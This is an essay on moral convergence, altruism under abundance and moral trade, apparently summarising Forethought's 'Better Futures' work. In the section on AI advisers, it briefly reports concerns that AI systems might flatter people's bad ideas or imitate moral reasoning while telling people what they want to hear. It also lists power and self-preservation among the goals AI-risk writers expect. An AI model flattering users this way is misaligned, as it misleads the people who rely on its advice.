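Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. People who voice unusual moral views risk disapproval and may find it harder to trade or cooperate with others. Over time, this pressure can change what they believe as well as what they say. The Mormon Church treated polygamy as a defining practice until the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation forbidding plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Britain pushed other countries to abolish the slave trade, and Germany and Japan adopted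 democratic values after losing the Second World War. Some of these changes were improvements, but the more powerful side could have pushed people towards worse views just as effectively.

Past moral progress is harder to interpret than it looks, because people today grew up with modern values and so naturally think values have been moving in the right direction. Forethought borrows a comparison from Douglas Hofstadter, in which friends standing along a beach at sunset each see a line of light on the water pointing straight at them, and any of them could easily feel lucky to be standing in exactly the right place.

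Even if values have been converging, the cause may not last. Liberal values may have spread because of who won particular wars, or because the industrial revolution began in Europe rather than China. They may have spread because they help modern economies grow, an advantage they could lose once human labour has no economic value. Or countries may have adopted similar values to make trade easier and war less likely. Forethought does not show that any of these explanations is correct, but each would explain the convergence without people having become better at finding moral truth.

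Some moral views also imply that much has got worse. If American women had continued to have at least four children each on average, the United States would now have more than a billion people, and a total utilitarian might regard the absence of those extra people as an enormous loss. Factory farms did not exist in 1900 but by 2025 were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year. A utilitarian could dispute the first example by arguing that such a large population would have made everyone worse off, but the second is harder to explain away.

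Moral progress might stop, because much of it has relied on the people being wronged to protest, strike and persuade others. Chickens can't do this, and neither can people who will never exist because a society chose to have too few children. Engineers could also design digital minds never to complain. Some people have come to oppose factory farming anyway, so change doesn't always depend on victims speaking up, but it will probably be slower and less reliable when they can't.

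### What surveys show about changing values

It is not even clear that the world's values have been converging. Forethought cites Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev's "Worldwide divergence of values" (2024), which uses World Values Survey data from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. For each of 40 questions that the survey asked in every round, Jackson and Medvedev calculated the average answer in each country and measured how widely these averages were spread. If countries were becoming more alike, the spread would shrink.

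The spread between countries' answers grew for 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most on questions about tolerance and obedience, rising by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% for whether euthanasia is, and 42% for whether children should learn to be obedient. Most of the difference arose between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, while neighbouring countries became more alike. The growth slowed in the later survey rounds, and the spread among a fixed set of 33 countries did not change significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s.

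Australians and Pakistanis have moved in opposite directions on whether obedience is an important quality in a child. In the survey's first round in each country, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis said it was. In the latest round, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did.

Between 2000 and the early 2020s, acceptance of homosexuality rose faster in Canada than in Hong Kong. On a scale from 0 to 1, it rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.30. This counts as divergence on Jackson and Medvedev's measure, but Hong Kong might reach the same point later. Average income roughly doubled in both places over the period, so growing rich was not enough to close the gap.

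A survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies also found that everyday norms had changed in a common direction but still differed across cultures. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) covers 150 norms about how to behave in particular situations.

These surveys are good evidence against the idea that trade, wealth and contact between cultures will bring values together within a few decades. Forethought says, however, that it has not vetted Jackson and Medvedev's study, and that the result may depend on which values researchers choose and how they weigh them. The surveys are much weaker evidence about the effects of reflection. Few respondents had thought for long about whether divorce is justifiable, and none were asked how galaxies should be used. Careful thought might lead people who gave opposite answers to agree, or show that people who gave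 the same answer had different reasons for it.

### The argument if there are no objective moral facts

Since neither history nor surveys can settle what ideal reflection would do, Forethought relies mainly on a philosophical argument. One half of it assumes that antirealism is true and runs roughly as follows:

1. Without objective moral facts, the correct view for each person is the one that they would endorse after reflecting in the way they think best.
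2. There is no objectively correct way to reflect, so people may reflect in different ways.
3. Ethics contains many questions that facts and consistency cannot settle.
4. People who start with different intuitions and reflect in different ways would therefore answer some of these questions differently.
5. If great futures are a narrow target, even a few different answers could cost a person most of the value they hoped for.

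It follows that an antirealist should not expect society to arrive at a view that they themselves would endorse.

The argument starts from reflection because simpler kinds of subjectivism rule out convergence almost immediately. If "better" just means whatever a person currently prefers, society can't adopt everyone's preferences at once, because people want different things and most care more about avoiding starvation themselves than about other people avoiding it. Some people might be content with the future even if nobody came to share their values, because all they want is a good life for themselves and their friends in a world that isn't terrible.

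An antirealist might hope that some methods of reflection are objectively better than others, and that people would reach the same conclusions if they all used the right one. *Should we expect moral convergence?* objects that a universal standard for how to reflect would be just as "spooky" as facts about what is good, and people usually become subjectivists because they find such facts mysterious. It is also hard to see why someone who rejects the supposedly correct method should use it instead of the one they prefer.

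Smith could answer that the demands of reason are less mysterious than moral facts, since everyone who forms beliefs or makes plans already accepts some of them. That is plausible for demands such as not contradicting oneself, but a perfectly consistent person can value almost anything, so Smith needs much stronger demands to make everyone's wishes converge. According to the draft, David Sobel accepts a subjectivist view based on idealised preferences but doubts that people's preferences would converge.

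Forethought calls the unsettled questions *free parameters*, since each person can answer them differently. Its main example is a pair of classical utilitarians who agree that the best future has the greatest total of pleasure minus suffering. By ordinary standards they have the same moral view. But before they can fill a galaxy with pleasure, they must agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of mind can feel it, and which experiences contain the most of it.

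Once the two utilitarians have agreed on a precise definition of pleasure, they could treat finding the kind of brain that produces it with the least energy as an engineering problem. But the definition may be harder to settle. Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* that quenching a thirst, listening to music, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy do not seem to share any distinctive feeling. If there is no common quality to measure, and no objective fact about which experience is better, the two utilitarians have to rely on their own judgments.

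Suppose one person values a calm kind of bliss at 100 per unit of resources and an intense kind at 10, and another has the opposite ratings. A universe filled with calm bliss would be perfect by the first person's values but would achieve only a tenth of the possible value by the second's. Their disagreement would hardly matter today, when both would support the same hospitals. It might also concern experiences that no human has ever had, or could have without becoming a different person. Forethought says that relying on shared human preferences to settle such questions is like expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack.

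Two people who aren't both utilitarians have even more to settle, including whether knowledge or nature matters in itself, how much of one good to give up for another, and exactly how fast extra amounts of a good lose value. *Should we expect moral convergence?* gives an example of how a small difference could become enormous. Suppose it takes slightly more resources to join experiences together into a continuing person than to create isolated moments of happiness. A total utilitarian would then fill the universe with isolated moments. On a critical-level view, each moment might count as a separate life that falls below the required level, which would make this universe astronomically bad.

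### Disagreement about how to reflect

People would also have to decide how to reflect. If they care about consistency, they must choose which conviction to give up when two conflict. Some people trust strong intuitions about particular cases, while others prefer a simple theory even when it has strange consequences. They may also disagree about how far to let reflection move them from their original views. Forethought points to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay "On the limits of idealized values" (2021) for a longer version of this argument.

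Carlsmith starts with an imaginary robot whose only goal, written into its program, is to make paperclips. It could become far more intelligent and still have the same goal, and anyone could check the program to see whether an improvement had changed its values. Human minds do not seem to contain a goal that someone could look up. Their desires, habits and beliefs are tangled together. According to the subjectivist, reflection determines what a person's real values are, so nobody can judge a method of reflection by whether it preserves those values.

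Suppose a novel with no false statements or bad arguments turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist wonders whether an ideal process of reflection would include reading it. Before reading it, they would call the effect brainwashing, but afterwards they would say the book had helped them see the truth. More knowledge doesn't obviously help settle whether to include the novel, because the altruist already knows what it would do.

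Carlsmith also imagines meeting a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, for reasons he can't understand, and says that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. It might know what he would really want, or it might have become an alien with the same past. His present attitudes may not determine which version of himself to trust, and he can't ask an idealised self without first deciding which one to ask.

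One person could therefore reach several different views by methods that seem equally good. This makes agreement between billions of people look less likely. It also weakens the antirealist's complaint that society might settle on the wrong values. If there is no fact about which of several views Carlsmith would hold after ideal reflection, there may be no fact about whether society has converged on his values.

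### Whether pleasure and pain could guide everyone

Perhaps the nature of experience could settle some of these questions even without objective moral facts. Part of being in pain is wanting it to stop, and pleasant experiences attract people. Antirealists who disagree about much else could then converge on creating the most attractive mental states and preventing the most aversive ones.

Forethought replies that people often value experiences that do not attract them. They push themselves through exhausting exercise, watch sad films and do things that frighten them because they think it will be good for them. People can also strongly want something they do not value, as some drug addicts do, and researchers have made mice want painful stimuli. So a scientist who knew how attractive every possible experience was would still not know which ones people would value.

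Pain seems more likely than pleasure to bring moral views together. Some people enjoy the pain of a hard run, but they can usually stop, and they don't want the worst agony they could feel. Almost everyone could plausibly agree, after reflection, that such agony is bad. But countless different futures would avoid it. To agree on which is best, people would also have to agree on which pleasures to create and whether anything besides pleasure matters.

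### Whether people would want others to get what they want

Some readers told Moorhouse and MacAskill that after reflection they would want other people's wishes to come true for their own sake. This could greatly reduce the value lost to disagreement. Suppose Ann and Bo want to use the universe in incompatible ways, and the value of each plan grows in proportion to the resources it receives. Ann gives 80% of the weight to her own plan and 20% to Bo getting what he wants. Getting everything is worth 0.8 to her and an even split is worth 0.5, so the split gives her 62.5% of the possible value. Even if Bo takes everything, she gets 25%. If she cared equally about both plans, she wouldn't mind how they divided the universe.

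Ann and Bo can disagree about what is worth building, as long as they care about each other's success. But they must also care about something else, or neither would have a plan for the other to support.

Forethought accepts that this kind of concern for each other's wishes would be a reason to expect convergence, but doubts that people should count on it. After extreme reflection, a person and their neighbour might be nothing like they are today. Expecting them still to care about each other's wishes may be like a six-year-old being sure that a classmate will be their best friend forever. The comparison is fair for people who care about others mainly because they are similar. It is less convincing for someone who thinks that anyone's wishes matter, however strange, although not everyone would come to think so.

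### How exactly people would have to agree

The free parameters make perfect agreement unlikely for antirealists, but a mostly-great future doesn't require it. Whether people can reach such a future depends on how much value each disagreement removes. If each one reduced the value of a future by 10%, and the losses multiplied, a person could disagree with the rest of society about six things and still get 53% of the value they hoped for. A seventh would bring this down to 48%. If each disagreement removed only 2%, it would take 35 of them to bring the value below half. But a single disagreement could do the same if society chose an experience that the person considered a hundredth as good as the best one.

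Forethought answers that value is probably fat-tailed, so nearly all experiences are worth less than half as much per unit of resources as the best ones. That makes large losses likely if people choose their favourite experiences more or less independently. But people who reflect from similar starting points might make similar, if not identical, choices. Whether an experience close to the best one is good enough depends on how quickly value falls as experiences become less like it. That can't be worked out by counting free parameters, or by counting bad experiences, since people don't choose at random.

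The same point applies to an argument in the draft *Should we expect moral convergence?* about how few arrangements of matter are extremely good. If the share is astronomically small, believing that people would ever choose one might seem to require extraordinary evidence. The draft replies that any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is also astronomically unlikely, yet people believe what they see when someone deals the cards. It also would not be astronomically surprising to learn that a civilisation trying to find the best arrangement had succeeded. The argument for convergence needs a reason why different people's searches would lead to the same arrangement.

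### Why moral facts would make shared belief likelier

Moral realism could give a reason to expect moral views to converge. If there are objective facts about value, then when two people disagree about which kind of bliss is better, at least one of them may be mistaken, as if they disagreed about a sum. People with different starting points often reach the same answer in mathematics because a good proof persuades nearly everyone who understands it. If the arguments for the correct moral view were just as persuasive, people's starting points might not matter much. Forethought therefore thinks that shared belief is more likely if realism is true.

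Experiencing certain states might also show people that those states are good. On this view, described in *Should we expect moral convergence?*, anyone who tried enough different experiences and reasoned well would come to value the same ones. But people might not explore widely enough. If some unusual state of matter produced experiences 100 times better than any others, a civilisation that never tried it could agree about everything it knew and still miss almost all the value.

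Even if moral facts exist, humans might not be able to discover them. The draft points out that humans descend from monkeys rather than from bees, lobsters or tigers, and that this has shaped what they care about. It would be remarkable luck if evolution had started humans near the moral truth and other animals far from it. Evolution also produced minds that can do advanced mathematics, so evolutionary origins do not always prevent people from finding the truth. But moral philosophers still disagree about what would count as checking a moral claim the way mathematicians check each other's proofs.

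Ideas can also spread for reasons other than their truth. In reply to the commenter's oil tanker comparison, Moorhouse said that a few truth-seekers will win people over only if the better views are also more persuasive. The commenter, writing under MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, thought that a few truth-seekers would still push society slightly in the right direction even if truth made no difference to how well ideas spread. The push could fail if the truth were so complicated that simpler, mistaken theories always spread faster. Even then, he suggested, a simple theory might be close to the truth, though that might be worth very little if great futures are a narrow target.

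If every civilisation came to share one moral view, that would not prove the view true. They might all come to value whatever helped them grow or gain power, because societies with other values had died out or lost control. Some philosophers avoid this problem by defining morality as whatever people would converge on. The draft mentions a view of this kind associated with Peter Railton, but warns that it may be oversimplifying him. The draft objects that, on such a view, people could make an act right just by changing what everyone would later agree on.

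Forethought thinks reflection is more likely to lead to very little moral convergence, or to convergence among many kinds of beings, than to the commonly expected result, in which humans agree with each other but not with aliens or AI systems. Shared human preferences are too vague to pick out the same narrow target for everyone, so something in the world would have to draw people towards it, such as very strong arguments or experiences whose value is plain to anyone who has them. Those arguments or experiences would probably draw other intelligent beings as well.

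The conclusion depends on the target being extremely narrow. If rough agreement were enough, a shared human nature might bring people together while aliens still reached different views. A reader of the draft also noted that if people are very unlikely to converge on the truth, our own moral views are probably mistaken too, and we may be badly placed to say what a good future would be.

### What AI advisers could add

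Superintelligent advisers would do most to bring moral views together if there are moral facts for them to discover. Whether or not moral realism is true, they could settle disputes about non-moral facts and point out mistakes in people's reasoning. But if people began with different values and no argument favoured one over another, better advice might only show them more precisely how they disagree.

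People might also choose advisers who tell them what they already believe. Forethought compares them to politicians, who usually appoint advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to act on it. Someone committed to a religion or to protecting nature could ask an AI to reason at enormous length while treating that commitment as fixed. Companies might also train their AI systems differently, so even people who asked the same open question would get different answers.

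An argument that convinces a superintelligence may also be impossible to explain to a person. Forethought compares this to convincing a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE that online privacy is important. The priest would first need to understand computers and much of modern life. A person could instead trust the AI's conclusion, but they would then need some other way of knowing that the AI was good at ethics.

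In a 2026 online discussion of the *Better Futures* essays, one participant warned that AI systems could fall behind in philosophy while improving rapidly at other things. Companies train them with large amounts of data or with quick, easy tests of whether an answer is right, and philosophy offers few such tests. The systems might even slow philosophy down by inventing bad arguments that sound good or persuading people that their own bad ideas are brilliant. The participant wanted to pause AI development soon, partly to work on this problem.

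Another participant expected AI to speed up philosophy more than science, because scientists have to wait for experiments while philosophers mostly need to think. He thought AI systems had been fairly good at philosophy so far, and that a pause would achieve more in about two years, when they could help more. But he agreed that they would not speed up philosophy at all if they could not do it properly. Moorhouse has similarly argued that, because people disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like, an AI might learn in training to imitate it while telling people what they want to hear.

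Fast thinking removes one obstacle to progress in philosophy, but it is not much use if nobody can recognise a good answer. Forethought suggests asking whether very different beings would reach the same moral views. Agreement between current AI systems would be a weak test of those views, because the systems learn from much of the same human writing and could have absorbed the same opinions. Their agreement would mean more if they had started with very different values.

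## Whether people would act on the correct view, and whether they need to

Even if reflection brought most people to the correct moral view, they might not act on it. Forethought gives the example of someone choosing a birthday present for their partner. This person might strongly suspect that, after countless years of careful thought, they would see no reason to favor their partner over a stranger and would spend the money differently. Most people in this position would still buy the present.

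Forethought suspects that most people today would think the idea of reflecting on what is best makes no sense, expect reflection to leave their views unchanged, or see their more reflective self as alien and not want to become it. This guess isn't based on a survey, but people rarely act as if they might be profoundly ignorant about morality. They mostly try to get more of what they want, including power.

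### If the truth is unwelcome

People are more likely to share moral beliefs if moral realism is true, but Forethought argues that they are then less likely to act on them. If moral facts don't depend on what people want, they may be far from what people want, and the correct view could seem weird to nearly everyone. Under subjectivism this gap is small, but people are less likely to agree.

Whether people would act on an unwelcome moral truth depends partly on how moral belief is connected to motivation. *Internalists* think a moral belief motivates by its nature, so anyone who comes to believe that stealing is wrong becomes at least somewhat more reluctant to steal. *Externalists* think someone could sincerely come to believe this and be just as willing to steal as before.

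Convergence looks more promising if internalism is true, but people would then have a reason to avoid learning anything that would make them act against their own interests. Forethought suggests that this may be why people dislike being lectured about their duty to give to charity. If externalism is true, everyone might learn the correct moral view and not change how they act, just as some people agree that they ought to give more to charity but don't.

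People won't inevitably avoid unwelcome moral truths or fail to act on them. To avoid such a truth, a person needs some idea of what it is and must not hear it from others. Externalism is only the view that moral beliefs might fail to motivate people, and often they do motivate them. Lopez, who studies how morality shapes political support for taxation and redistribution, cites growing evidence that a sense of ethical duty is a main reason people contribute voluntarily to public goods, even when this leaves them worse off. It is less clear whether they would make the same sacrifices for a moral view they found bizarre.

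The claim that the truth would seem alien also needs more support than Forethought gives it. It has some support, since every precise theory about the value of the future has consequences that many people find hard to believe. But philosophers test moral theories largely against intuitions about particular cases, so there would be little evidence for a theory that contradicted almost all of these intuitions. Such a theory might still be true, but then the main obstacle would be getting people to believe it. And some realists think that things people already want, such as pleasant experiences, are what is valuable.

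An alien morality would also meet less resistance where people have no strong wishes. Parents would oppose a view that required them to neglect their children, but filling a distant galaxy with strange, blissful minds would take nothing from their daily lives. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* makes the related point that people's "amoral" preferences tend to concern how their own lives go, not how matter is arranged across the universe. On linear views, nearly all the achievable value is in distant galaxies, which is where people might resist the correct moral view least.

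But some people do care what happens there. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes people who think a great future must have recognisably human values. A future run by AI successors might seem empty to them, even if those successors had reflected at length and did nothing humans would find morally offensive.

### What people would do with enormous wealth

Some people expect altruism to outweigh self-interest once everyone is rich. Advanced AI could make the people who decide how society develops millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. Most people want some things for themselves and some for others, and their selfish wants tend to run out first. Once those were met, they could spend the rest of their wealth on other people.

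MacAskill expresses this with the formula *U*(*x*, *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *y*, where *x* is what a person spends on themselves, *y* is what they spend altruistically, and *f* rises more and more slowly as *x* grows. Economists call such preferences quasilinear.

For example, let *f*(*x*) = 100 ln *x*. If a person already spends *x* on themselves, spending one more unit on themselves adds about 100/*x* to their satisfaction, while spending it on others always adds 1. They therefore spend their first 100 units of income on themselves and the rest on others. The altruistic share is half at an income of 200, 90% at 1,000 and 99.99% at one million.

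Even a very weak concern for others would eventually have the same effect. If each unit spent on others added only 0.001, the person would spend at most 100,000 on themselves and give away the rest, which would be 90% of an income of one million and 99.99% of one billion.

The argument fails if selfish wants have no limit. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Others might collect galaxies or want ever more shrines to themselves. Some wants are *positional*, meaning they depend on having more than somebody else. For example, two rivals who each want the larger galactic-scale art installation could keep adding to their own forever.

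Suppose the person in the example also collects galaxies, and each unit spent on the collection adds 1.1 to their satisfaction. They would stop spending on their ordinary needs at about 91 and spend everything else on galaxies. However rich they became, they would give nothing away. If each unit spent on galaxies added only 0.9, they would ignore galaxies and give exactly as much as before. So in this model, a very rich person spends almost everything on whichever want has the slowest decline in added satisfaction as spending rises, and a small difference between two such wants can determine which one gets the money.

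Forethought accepts that if people deliberately decide how to use the universe's resources, most of them would probably go to the preferences with the most slowly diminishing returns. But these preferences could be selfish or ideological. A religious movement might always want more galaxies, and even sincere altruists might spend everything on a mistaken idea of what is good. Forethought therefore expects altruistic spending to grow as a share of the total, but sees no strong reason to think that it will become the majority or serve the correct view.

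### What billionaires' giving shows

The richest people today give away a small share of what they have, which suggests that wealth alone doesn't make people altruistic. Forethought reports very little correlation between wealth and the share of it that people give to charity, and says the correlation within rich countries may even be negative. Using figures from August 2025, it puts the total wealth of the world's billionaires at around $16 trillion. At a real return of 5%, they could give away about $800 billion a year without reducing this wealth. They give about $50 billion a year, or around 6% of that amount.

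MacAskill adds in a footnote that giving may be 20–50% of what billionaires spend, because they reinvest most of their income. That would put their spending at $100–250 billion a year. The two percentages give very different impressions of billionaires' generosity, and which is fairer depends on what they eventually do with their savings. A billionaire who planned to give away everything at death would look miserly every year until then, while one who never gave the money away would have chosen to accumulate wealth instead of helping others.

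The $50 billion is also a rough estimate. People with more than $30 million gave an estimated $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth. If they also did a quarter of the giving, they gave $40–50 billion. Because this method assumes that billionaires give the same share of their wealth as the rest of the group, it can't show whether people become more generous when they become billionaires.

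These figures are strong evidence against the idea that people become mainly altruistic as soon as they can afford everything they need. They are weaker evidence about people billions of times richer than people are today. Billionaires may also be unusually competitive or fond of money, so if everyone were that rich, people might be more generous than billionaires are now. One reader commented on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary that richer people tend to care more about political issues beyond their material needs. Moorhouse replied that, even for the ultra-wealthy, thinking about ethics competes with other leisure activities, and social competition still affects how they behave.

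Perhaps people give a roughly fixed share of their income. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) notes that such a model can describe how people behave today. Someone who always gave 6% would still give 6% after becoming a billion times richer. The billionaire figures are compatible with this model, but also with selfish wants that never run out or with altruism that takes over only at much greater wealth.

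### When weak altruism could be enough

Even people with unlimited selfish wants might spend nearly everything on shared moral goals if they acted together. In one of Forethought's examples, 10 billion people have $10,000 each. They want basic goods such as food, simulated copies of themselves, and new civilisations full of flourishing people. Each person's satisfaction is

*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*,

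where *x* is what they spend on basic goods, *y* is what they spend on copies of themselves, and *g* is what everyone together spends on flourishing civilisations.

A person deciding alone gets five billion times as much satisfaction from a dollar spent on copies as from one spent on civilisations, so they spend $400 on basic goods and $9,600 on copies. But if all 10 billion people agree to contribute equally, each dollar a person gives brings $10 billion to the civilisations. This adds 0.05 to their satisfaction, twice what a dollar spent on copies adds. Each person now spends $100 on basic goods and $9,900 on civilisations, and by the formula their satisfaction rises from 260 to 505.

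The agreement works only if more than five billion people take part. Each of them would also rather keep buying copies while the others pay, so they need a way to prevent free-riding, such as taxation. And if people give a fixed share of their income whatever it achieves, making their contributions more effective won't persuade them to give more.

If such agreements are possible, what people all value at least slightly may matter more than how altruistic they are. That shared goal could be worthless or bad, and Forethought mentions sadism and nothingness as examples. Coordination could therefore make up for weak motivation but not for mistaken moral beliefs.

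### Whether patient savers would inherit the future

Altruists might also come to own most of the world's wealth without converting anyone. Most people care less about consumption in the distant future than about consumption now. Impartial altruists have more reason to save, because their investments could eventually help more people. They might also choose to have more children. Their values could then spread because their wealth and numbers grew faster than other people's.

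Suppose patient savers begin with 1% of all wealth and reinvest their full 5% return every year, while everyone else spends enough that their wealth grows by only 2% a year. The savers would own about 15% of all wealth after 100 years, half after about 160 and 98% after 300. If they began with only a millionth of the wealth, they would need nearly 480 years to own half. Savers could therefore lose their chance if people soon make the most important decisions about the future and nobody can undo them.

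Forethought also points out that patience isn't the same as altruism. Someone might save because they care as much about their own pleasure in a thousand years as about their pleasure today, or because they belong to a movement with a misguided plan for the very long term. Caring equally about all future times might even be a moral mistake.

There is some evidence that concern for the future goes together with wider moral concern. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2023) found that longtermists, who place great moral importance on future generations, also valued people alive today, outsiders and nature more than the general population did. But many patient savers may not care about future generations, so the finding may not apply to them. The study also measured moral attitudes, which may not predict how much people save.

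Natural selection and economic competition could also favour selfishness. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models people who use AI systems to limit their own options so that others can trust them to cooperate. This encourages *conditional cooperators*, who cooperate when they expect others to. But it also gives selfish people a material advantage, so the share of cooperators falls, and eventually nobody uses these systems. Letting people refuse to deal with one another sometimes prevents this. The result is theoretical, but it shows that altruistic values won't necessarily spread just because altruists are patient.

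### If nobody aims at the good

If too few people are motivated to do what is best, humanity might still reach a near-best future by accident. This looks unlikely on a fussy view, on which fewer than 1% of likely futures would be mostly great without extra effort.

A process can hit a narrow target without anyone aiming at it if something steers it there. Flight evolved more than once, although no animal was trying to invent it, because animals that could fly left more descendants. An optimist about the future needs to identify something that would similarly connect what people want with what is best. But if ordinary motives reliably led to great futures, such futures would be common without special effort, so the target would not be narrow.

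Self-interest is the most obvious motive that might lead people to a good outcome they aren't aiming for. Hardly anyone has tried to make the whole world rich, but humanity is now vastly richer than it was a few centuries ago. Adam Smith observed that people get their dinner because butchers, brewers and bakers look after their own interests. Self-interest made people richer because two people can both gain by trading or working together, and laws and markets helped them do so. Perhaps people who each wanted a good life could produce a near-best world in much the same way.

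Forethought thinks people seeking the best life for themselves could bring about a near-best future if two philosophical claims are true. The first is that total utilitarians are right about what makes a future valuable. The second, which Forethought calls *meta-ethical hedonism*, is that people can feel the goodness of an experience directly, much as people in agony can hardly help noticing their pain. They therefore tend to believe that the experience is good. If both claims are true, people pursuing their own best lives would tend to discover the same valuable experiences and fill the world with them.

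They would still have to create enough of these experiences. If 10 billion people each used a single star system perfectly, they would use only about one trillionth of the 10²² stars within humanity's possible reach. On a linear view, that future would be worth almost nothing compared with the best feasible one. This route may therefore depend on people having the unlimited selfish wants that undermine the argument from abundance. On this theory of value, someone who wanted endless blissful copies of themselves would be filling the universe with the right thing, provided that identical copies add value separately.

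People seeking the best experiences might also be unable to have them without becoming quite different beings, just as a bat can't find out what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. Most people acting out of self-interest would not create such experiences for someone else. Forethought allows that personal identity may be fluid enough for many people to have these experiences, or that people might stop caring about identity after reflection. It thinks both claims have some merit but advises against being confident in either.

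What people want for themselves can easily differ from what is best overall. People acting only on self-interest might not create happy people if doing so brought them no benefit, and might create miserable digital servants if that benefited them. Nature or beauty could have value even if it benefits nobody. On some egalitarian views, making the richest people better off can make the world worse by increasing inequality. People might also misjudge what is good for them. If hedonism is true, the best life might involve turning oneself into a machine for having pleasant experiences, which many people would refuse to do.

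The comparison with wealth is weak for similar reasons. Anyone can see why money is useful, but philosophers still disagree about what makes a life good. It is also unclear whether self-interest has made humanity as rich as it could have been. If people had worked for the wealth of the whole world, as termites work for their colony, they might have produced much more in the long run.

### Goods that people want as a means to something else

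Almost any goal requires some knowledge and engineering, and many plans also involve spreading life or building complex systems. If some of these things are good in themselves, people will create value even while pursuing something else.

But people tend to produce less of something when they want it only as a means. Forethought compares Alice, who wants to own as many books as possible, with Bob, who buys books because he finds it useful to be well read. Alice will probably end up with far more books, including many that she never opens. If knowledge were the only thing of value and grew in proportion to the resources spent on it, a civilisation that put 5% of its resources into research would achieve only 5% of the possible value.

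The most useful things also need not be good in themselves. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) lists the goals that writers on AI risk commonly expect to help with any other goal: power, resources, self-preservation, intelligence and removing obstacles. Intelligence is somewhat connected to knowledge, which many people value for its own sake. But a civilisation could become very powerful, remove every obstacle and still have nothing worthwhile to do with its power. Some useful things might even be bad in themselves, in which case people would make the future worse by pursuing their goals efficiently.

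Even people who want only a good life nearby, and nothing they find morally repugnant elsewhere, might have to persuade others not to do such things. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse suggests that they could do this through trade.

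## How trade lets rival moral views both gain

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farmed animals. Her friend Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty but eats meat because he doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that he will become a vegetarian and she will give 1% of her income to fight poverty.

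Neither has changed the other's mind. Paul enjoys many vegetarian dishes, so giving up meat is a small sacrifice, and in return a cause he cares about deeply gets several hundred dollars a year. Victoria used to give about $100 a year to poverty charities and wouldn't give 1% of her income for their sake alone, but she does so under the deal because it roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering. Each gives up something they consider minor for something they consider important, so both can judge that the world is better for it.

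An exchange can be a moral trade even if one side wants only money, as when Victoria pays a stranger to stop eating meat. But two charities that swap a car for a website redesign are not making a moral trade, even if both think the world gains, because the swap depends on their different needs rather than on different values.

People with opposite aims can trade if they also have an aim in common. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. If the two donations would cancel out, both people would do better by giving the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support. If each instead thinks their own side uses money twice as well as the other, each sees the original donations as worth a net $500 to their own side. They should still prefer the deal if they think a dollar does more than a quarter as much good at Oxfam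 as in their own campaign.

Some moral trades already happen. In 1987 Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon. *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc 2025) treats this as a moral trade and reports that more than 140 similar swaps have followed. The website Repledge was set up before the 2012 US presidential election to cancel Democratic donations against Republican ones and send the money to charity, but it never ran. Ord suspects that legal doubts stopped it, since the Federal Election Commission had split 3–3 on the question. Pelc writes that the commission eventually approved the site but that its founder lacked the money to run it.

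### The baseline and the problem of trust

Ord measures the gains from a trade against what would have happened without one. A deal is acceptable only if neither side does worse than this baseline by its own standards.

Sometimes no simple deal benefits both sides. Suppose two people each value an afternoon working alone on their own project at 50, working together on it at 100, and working together on the other person's project at 40. Neither will join the other. But if they toss a coin to choose a project to work on together, each has an expected value of 70, so both should prefer the coin toss to working alone. They could also choose one person's project if that person gave enough to a charity the other favours.

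Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria needs to know that Paul isn't secretly eating meat. She could check up on him occasionally, or they could both deposit money that either would lose by breaking the agreement. It is harder for her to know whether he was about to become a vegetarian anyway, in which case she is paying for nothing. Paul may not know this himself. Ord thinks contract law can't help with this problem, and that it is smallest in short deals between friends or people known to be honest.

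People can also change the baseline on purpose. Someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Ord replies that people would stop making such offers if they believed the offers did more harm than good. That would limit the damage, but it would also end the useful trades. (Threats exploit the baseline more directly.)

### Making a deal instead of fighting

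In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two groups racing to build the first artificial general intelligence. The winner will control everything humanity could ever reach. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to end most suffering in the wild, even if that means removing most habitats. Each group has a 50% chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so fighting for control has an expected value of 50 for each.

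The two groups could instead agree to remove about 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. Some of every species would survive. Tomasik suggests that both groups might value this outcome at about 60, and they would get it with certainty. Both gain because each can get what it wants most by giving way on what matters less to it.

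A weaker group can gain too. In another of Tomasik's examples, the welfarists have only a 20% chance of winning. Under a standard rule from bargaining theory, they get a deal worth about 34 instead of 20, and the ecologists get about 88 instead of 80.

But some people would rather fight than compromise. If someone thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, half the matter in the universe is worth only a quarter as much to them as all of it. A 50% chance of getting everything is worth half as much, so they should prefer the gamble. Tomasik thinks such views are rare. He also notes that a deal is no better than a fight, apart from avoiding the damage, when two groups want completely incompatible things, value every unit of resources equally and don't mind risk. To them, a guaranteed third of the universe is worth the same as a one-in-three chance of all of it.

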